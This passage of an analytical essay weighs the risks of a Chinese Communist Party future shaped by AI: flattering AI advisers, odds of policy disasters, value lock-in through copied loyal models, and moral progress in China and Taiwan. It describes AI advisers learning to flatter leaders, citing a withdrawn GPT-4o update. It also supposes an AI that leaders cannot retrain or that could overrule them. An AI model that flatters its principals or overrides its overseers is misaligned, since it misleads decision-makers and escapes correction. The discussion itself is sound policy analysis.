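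An AI adviser could also learn to tell the leader what he wants to hear. Fan and colleagues compare the famine with a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which a boss judges his workers subjectively, so they learn to report whatever he already believes. Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which creates a similar incentive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The boss in Prendergast's model knows that his workers flatter him and takes this into account, but Mao apparently did not. A leader might be even less likely to suspect flattery from an AI, since it has no career to protect.

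Chinese rules make this more likely. As AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* notes, China has said explicitly that it wants AI to carry its own values, and companies already have to train models to give acceptable answers about politics. Even if the leaders kept a franker model for themselves, its engineers would have to decide how it should answer questions about a policy that bore Xi's name, and a critical answer could damage their careers.

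An AI adviser that leaders could not punish or retrain might solve the problem of officials misreporting out of fear. It could check every province's figures and keep repeating unwelcome forecasts. But a leader who controlled the AI could have it altered much more easily than Mao could dismiss Peng Dehuai, a famous general whom he had to confront in front of the whole leadership. Sending the AI's advice to the entire Central Committee, or publishing it, would make it harder to ignore, but the Party would have to accept a critic it did not control, which it has rarely done. If the AI could overrule the leaders, it might prevent a disaster, but the Party would no longer be in charge.

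In the discussion under Delaney's essay, one participant expected many copies of a single AI to make the economy's decisions, because copies with the same values would waste less effort. The copies would probably also make the same mistakes. Fewer counties might then try a different policy, as Yicheng did.

### How large is the risk?

Suppose, for illustration, that each five-year term carries a 2% chance of a policy disaster that kills at least a million people. The chance of getting through ten terms without one is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so the chance of at least one disaster in fifty years is about 18%. At 1% per term, it is about 10%.

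The Party's record gives very different rates depending on where the count starts and what it includes.

| Starting point | Disasters counted | Five-year terms to 2026 | Rate per term | Chance of at least one in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Famine and Cultural Revolution | 15.4 | 13% | 75% |
| 1976 | None | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 1976 | Exit from zero-COVID | 10 | 10% | 65% |

Counting disasters from 1949 is too pessimistic because it treats today's Party as if it were still Mao's, despite how much the economy has changed. But a count that starts in 1976 leaves out the two worst disasters, even though the concentration of power that allowed them has partly returned. Whether to include the exit from zero-COVID is also debatable, since many of the people who died might have died however China reopened.

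Fifty years without a disaster would also be weak evidence that the risk is zero. If the true risk were 2% per five-year term, the Party would have an 82% chance of avoiding disaster for that long, and even at 13% it would have a 25% chance. The record since 1976 is therefore compatible with a risk of 1% or 2% per term, but also with some much higher risks.

These calculations also assume that each term is independent of the last, yet Mao caused both of the worst disasters. Suppose instead that one ruler in ten is reckless and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each term, while the others cause none. The average risk per term is still 2%. With a new ruler every term, the risk of at least one disaster in fifty years would still be 18%. If one ruler, or a line of like-minded heirs, held power throughout, that risk would fall to about 9%, because nine times in ten the country would have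 a safe ruler. But under a reckless one, it could expect two disasters in fifty years. AI that protected rulers from their rivals would make it more likely that the country's risk depended on a single ruler or line of heirs in this way.

The size of a disaster also depends on whether other countries can help. In 1961 China began importing millions of tonnes of grain, mostly from Canada and Australia, which had not copied the Great Leap. If the Party led the whole world and imposed a mistaken policy everywhere, there might be no unaffected countries to buy from.

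## Moral reflection and the locking-in of values

Oscar Delaney's main objection to a future led by the Party is that it might make a moral mistake and never find out. Moral mistakes are harder to notice than a famine, which people know about even when the government hides it, because they go hungry. Most people in slave-owning societies thought slavery was normal, and it lasted for thousands of years.

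Delaney expects the average person in such a future to live fairly well, but he would still rather the United States led. One reason is that he thinks Chinese developers would put less effort into keeping AI under control, though he grants that a state-run project might avoid races between rival Chinese laboratories. His more important reason is that the best futures would be very different from today's world, and people would reach them only by changing their moral views. In recent centuries people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. Delaney's impression is that most of these changes began in the West, and he expects that a few Party leaders with a monopoly on power would stop such changes.

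### How a pleasant future could lose most of its value

Delaney does not quantify the loss, but Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) offer a way to do so in *No Easy Eutopia*. They measure a future against the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and call it "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. They also suggest treating a future's value as the product of several factors, so one bad factor can ruin the result even if the others are excellent.

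The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They assume that digital minds, the conscious computer beings in Delaney's far future, turn out to be possible.

| Factor (1 is the best possible) | Moral views stop changing | Moral views keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| How well people live | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| How well society treats digital minds | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| How far it creates the lives most worth living | 0.3 | 0.7 |
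| Share of the best feasible value | 5% | 44% |

People live equally well in both futures, but the first is worth about an eighth as much as the second because of how it treats beings that a visitor would probably not think to ask about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, so a future worth 5% is as good as a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of human extinction. Someone who accepted the table would have to prefer a 10% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of the pleasant future worth 5%. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they would be right to conclude that they don't share the moral view behind the table.

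A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns that a low-scoring future need not be bleak, since today's world with all the harm removed might score very low too. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* instead objects that factors between zero and one leave out futures worse than nothing. If digital minds suffered in huge numbers, their factor should be negative, and the pleasant future in the table would be a disaster.

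An open society might not do well on this scale either. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5% to 10% of what it could be, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, the research organisation he works with. That estimate covers every future, including democratic ones. So Delaney's argument is best read as claiming that open societies have some chance of finding a much better future, and that a closed one would give up that chance.

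### How values could become permanent

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs for a very long time and cannot be changed from within. Scriptures and constitutions have lasted for centuries because people can copy them exactly, but each generation reinterprets them, as the Party has done with Marx. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could prevent such reinterpretation. A model trained to hold certain values could apply them to cases nobody foresaw, and a regime could copy the model as exactly as a text. They thought a dominant institution built this way could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

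The Party would start by training a model to judge questions as its leaders would, then store copies in several places. Stored data decays, but computers can compare copies and repair the damaged one. If, for illustration, each copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an error at a given point, a majority vote among three copies would fail only if at least two had an error there in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance would be about 1 in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so it would not protect the values against a war or someone who deliberately changed every copy.

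The Party would then give copies of the model the jobs that officials and police do now. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The copies would not have time to change their views, as human officials do over a career.

The Party would also need to control the next generation, because values often change when young people grow up with ideas their parents didn't have. It already runs the schools and censors the models that children learn from, and for 35 years it limited how many children most couples could have. Its control over digital minds could be much tighter, since whoever ran the computers could choose which minds to copy and what they learned. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology that lets people make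 their own or their children's beliefs much harder to change.

The last step would be to remove outside rivals, through conquest or a world government. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever settled a distant star system first might keep it indefinitely, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances. Defence might also become easier on Earth. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that a harsh regime could then survive for a very long time in part of the world without conquering the rest. It cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 74% chance of several powers sharing the world after transformative AI. In that case the Party could lock in values at home, but foreign ideas would still exist for people in China to discover.

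Any of these steps could fail. Training is the most doubtful, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable AI holds the values its developers intended. The Party would also have to decide which values to preserve. Its twelve core socialist values include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, and a model that applied the ordinary meanings of those words would not censor reliably.

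### Does moral progress need open argument?

The British campaign against the slave trade fits Delaney's view of moral progress well. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against it. Few of them could vote, but they could hold meetings, print pamphlets and petition Parliament, which banned the trade in 1807. But Britain then used its navy and treaties to make other countries stop, so the change did not spread by argument alone.

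Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that moral progress follows from open societies or will continue. Modern people naturally think modern values are an improvement, because those values shaped them. Liberal views might have spread only because of which countries happened to industrialise first and win the big wars. Their spread might also reflect an economy that rewards educated, independent workers, and AI could end that economy. Some things have also got worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

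Taiwan provides a partial test, because it shares much of its cultural heritage with the mainland and was a one-party dictatorship until the late 1980s. Annette Lu, who led Taiwan's feminist movement in the 1970s, spent more than five years in prison after speaking at a human rights rally in 1979, and became vice-president in 2000. Taiwan banned the eating of dogs and cats in 2017, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage.

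Taiwan's dispute over same-sex marriage shows that public opinion in an open society can change after a political conflict. The constitutional court ruled for same-sex couples in 2017, but in a referendum the next year about 72% of voters wanted the civil code to keep marriage between a man and a woman. The legislature complied with the ruling by passing a separate law. In government surveys, support for same-sex marriage rose from about 37% in 2018 to over 60% in 2023.

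Delaney uses Taiwan to argue that the obstacle is the Party's system of government, not Chinese culture. The comparison supports him, but not conclusively, because Taiwan is richer than the mainland and has depended on the United States for its security, which gave it a reason to look liberal. But income cannot explain everything. When Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, its income per head was about $13,500, close to China's today, though a dollar bought more then. Taiwan also has not adopted every cause that Western liberals favour. It carried out an execution in January 2025, and most people there support the death penalty.

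### China's record on widening moral concern

The Party has sometimes widened moral concern faster than open societies did. Its 1950 Marriage Law banned arranged marriage, concubinage and child betrothal, and gave women an equal right to divorce. In 1997 China dropped the offence of "hooliganism", which police had used against gay men, and in 2001 its psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental illness.

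The government has been much less willing to let people campaign for such changes. In March 2015 police detained five feminists who planned to hand out stickers about sexual harassment on public transport, and held them for 37 days. China's first law against domestic violence, one of the feminists' aims, took effect a year later. In June 2024 a court sentenced Huang Xueqin, a journalist who had helped women speak out about harassment, to five years in prison for inciting subversion. Being gay is legal, but it is hard to organise gay people. Shanghai's Pride festival ended in 2020, WeChat closed dozens of student LGBT accounts in 2021, and the Beijing LGBT Center shut in 2023.

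Animal campaigners have had more freedom to act. In 2011 activists in Beijing blocked a lorry carrying about 500 dogs to slaughter and bought the dogs to free them. Shenzhen banned the eating of dogs and cats in 2020. Legal scholars published a draft animal protection law in 2009, but the legislature did not take it up. China kills about 700 million pigs a year, roughly half the world's total. Delaney admits that American factory farming is also awful and that the United States may not be much better. World Animal Protection, a charity, graded countries' animal laws from A to G in 2020 and gave China an E and the United States a D.

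This record fits a narrower version of Delaney's claim. A one-party state can improve its treatment of women, gay people or animals, sometimes quickly, if its leaders want to. People outside the leadership have few ways to change leaders' minds, and they can be imprisoned for organising support. Forethought notes that past victims of injustice won many changes by protesting and striking on their own behalf, which chickens cannot do. Many people living under the Party cannot do so safely either.

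### Chinese sources of moral change

China has traditions of its own that could support wider moral concern, although Delaney finds the moral schools he favours, such as utilitarianism, mostly in the West. In the fifth century BC, more than 2,000 years before the English utilitarians, the philosopher Mozi argued for impartial care for everyone, condemned wars of conquest and judged policies by their benefit to the people. Mencius praised a king who could not bear to see an ox led to slaughter, and Chinese Buddhists have avoided meat for centuries.

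Kang Youwei, a reformer who campaigned against the binding of girls' feet, had a more radical moral vision than most Western thinkers of his time. In his *Book of Great Unity*, written mostly around 1900, he imagined a world without nations or racial hierarchy, where people no longer killed animals for food. Mao wrote in 1949 that Kang had not found the way to reach this unity, implying that the Party had.

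The history behind these ideas also supports the case for pluralism. Mozi and Mencius lived when China was divided into rival states, and a philosopher whom one ruler ignored could try another court. After Qin conquered the other states in 221 BC, its first emperor ordered the burning of many philosophical and historical books, according to the Han historian Sima Qian. Later dynasties also produced important philosophy, but the period that Chinese scholars remember for its "hundred schools" came before unification, when no single ruler could silence a thinker everywhere.

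Defenders of the Party can also answer that it has often changed course. Since 1949 it has collectivised the farms and returned them to families, attacked capitalists and admitted them as members, and limited births and then encouraged them. Few democracies have changed their policies as much. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the Party's current doctrine to last forever, but a weaker one to Delaney, because most of these changes came from the leaders, and the biggest came only after Mao died. A leader who lived much longer, or who passed power to an AI trained on his own judgments, could take away the opportunity for change that a leader's death provides.

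### Harsh beliefs in open societies

Liberal societies have also done terrible things while believing in their own goodness. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist points out that the United States encouraged and helped the anti-communist killings of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966. One of the essay's writers agreed that American support was horrible but replied that liberal democracies can correct themselves, and that the United States later declassified the evidence. That correction came decades too late to help the victims, but it lets Americans today argue openly about what their government did. A lock-in would remove that ability.

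Another commenter under Delaney's essay wrote that some of the cruellest moral beliefs are also more common in the West, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. A researcher who had surveyed people about this replied that the data showed the opposite. The survey, published in 2025 in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, covered 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, of whom 1,084 passed the quality checks and were kept in the sample.

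One question was whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" supporters only if they agreed, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Between 11% and 14% of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. On two similar questions, about whether people wanted such a system or would create one themselves, the figures were 7% to 11% in the first three countries and 16% to 24% in the other three.

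There is good reason to doubt the comparison. A reader noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. The researchers explained that the table included people who had failed the quality checks, and that the figure among those who passed was 10%. Such a large drop suggests that many Chinese respondents answered carelessly, and the checks may not have caught them all.

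The researchers replied that their strict measure was meant to screen out random answers, and that it gave similar results when they included people who had failed the checks. Arithmetic supports the first point. People clicking at random would agree with the hell question about 3 times in 7 and choose "Forever" about once in 11, so only about 4% of them would meet the conditions. But a person who always picked the strongest option would meet them every time. Translation could also change what the questions meant, and people who take online surveys are not typical of their countries.

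Even if the numbers are right, they are weak evidence of what the Party would do. Its doctrine has no hell, and the Party says the camps in Xinjiang were meant to change people, not to punish them forever. The survey is a better argument against letting a small group in any of the six countries make permanent decisions, since the group might share a belief that most people reject.

### Would redistribution matter more?

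The commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* who expected the Party to share AI's wealth more equally thought doing so was at least 100 times as important as free speech. That may be close to right for people alive during the transition, since they need an income to live and most seldom want to publish political essays. But in the illustrative table, raising the score for how well people live from 0.9 to 1 would increase the value of the first future only from 5.4% to 6%. Whether redistribution or speech matters more therefore depends partly on whether one is considering people alive now or the trillions who might live later.

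Another commenter in the same discussion argued that Americans would get several chances to change direction before anything became permanent, and might vote for a generous income if AI took their jobs. People who cannot criticise the government have no such way to protect an income they already have.

### What Chinese institutions say about AI's moral status

The treatment of digital minds produced much of the loss in the illustrative table. Official Chinese texts mostly treat AI as a tool that people must control. Ethical norms that a science ministry committee published in 2021 require that AI always stay under human control. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that an AI model has no free will and is not a legal person, so it cannot be the author of a picture it generates. The 2024 safety framework that the internet regulator backed lists AI becoming self-aware among the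 ways people might lose control of it, but does not address whether a self-aware machine could be harmed.

Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has advised the government on AI ethics, has argued for a future in which humans and advanced AI live in symbiosis and have obligations to each other. His work shows that the subject is not taboo in China, but his position isn't official policy.

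No major government has a policy on AI welfare, and the US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers everywhere to have a financial reason to train AI systems to prefer servitude, or to deny being conscious whether or not they are. The Party would have the same reason, with more money at stake, if AI produced most of its income. It could also stop anyone else from investigating whether the denials were true.

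### What the conclusion depends on

If there are moral truths and a superintelligence could discover them, even a dictator might learn what the best future looks like and create it. Forethought says that a surprising number of people who read its drafts believed something like this. Forethought doubts it, because people may start from different values, reflect in different ways and reach very different conclusions. A ruler might also not care about the answer. For this to happen in China, Party leaders would have to ask a model for its honest moral opinion and accept a conclusion that made them look wrong, and their current rules for chatbots suggest they would be unlikely to do so.

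If there are no moral truths to discover, it is harder to say that the Party would be mistaken. The case for pluralism then rests on compromise. Forethought thinks the most likely way to reach a mostly great future is for groups with different values to trade with each other, for example by agreeing to create lives that are both blissful and wise. That requires several groups with bargaining power, and the Party has rarely tolerated any besides itself.

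People who value diversity for its own sake would want pluralism whether or not there are moral truths, but pluralism has risks too. One commenter under Delaney's essay worried that Western subcultures could break away with vast computing power and govern themselves. Some of these communities might be wonderful, but others might torture digital minds, and no outside authority could stop them.

The conclusion also depends on whether the Party's ideology would keep changing while the Party stayed in power. It has already abandoned much of what it believed in 1958 while keeping its monopoly on power. If this continued, its moral views might keep changing for centuries, and some of the changes might be improvements. Leaders could decide that animals or digital minds deserved protection, as they decided in 1950 that women deserved the right to divorce. But people outside the leadership would have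 little power to start such a change, or to reverse one that turned out to be a mistake.
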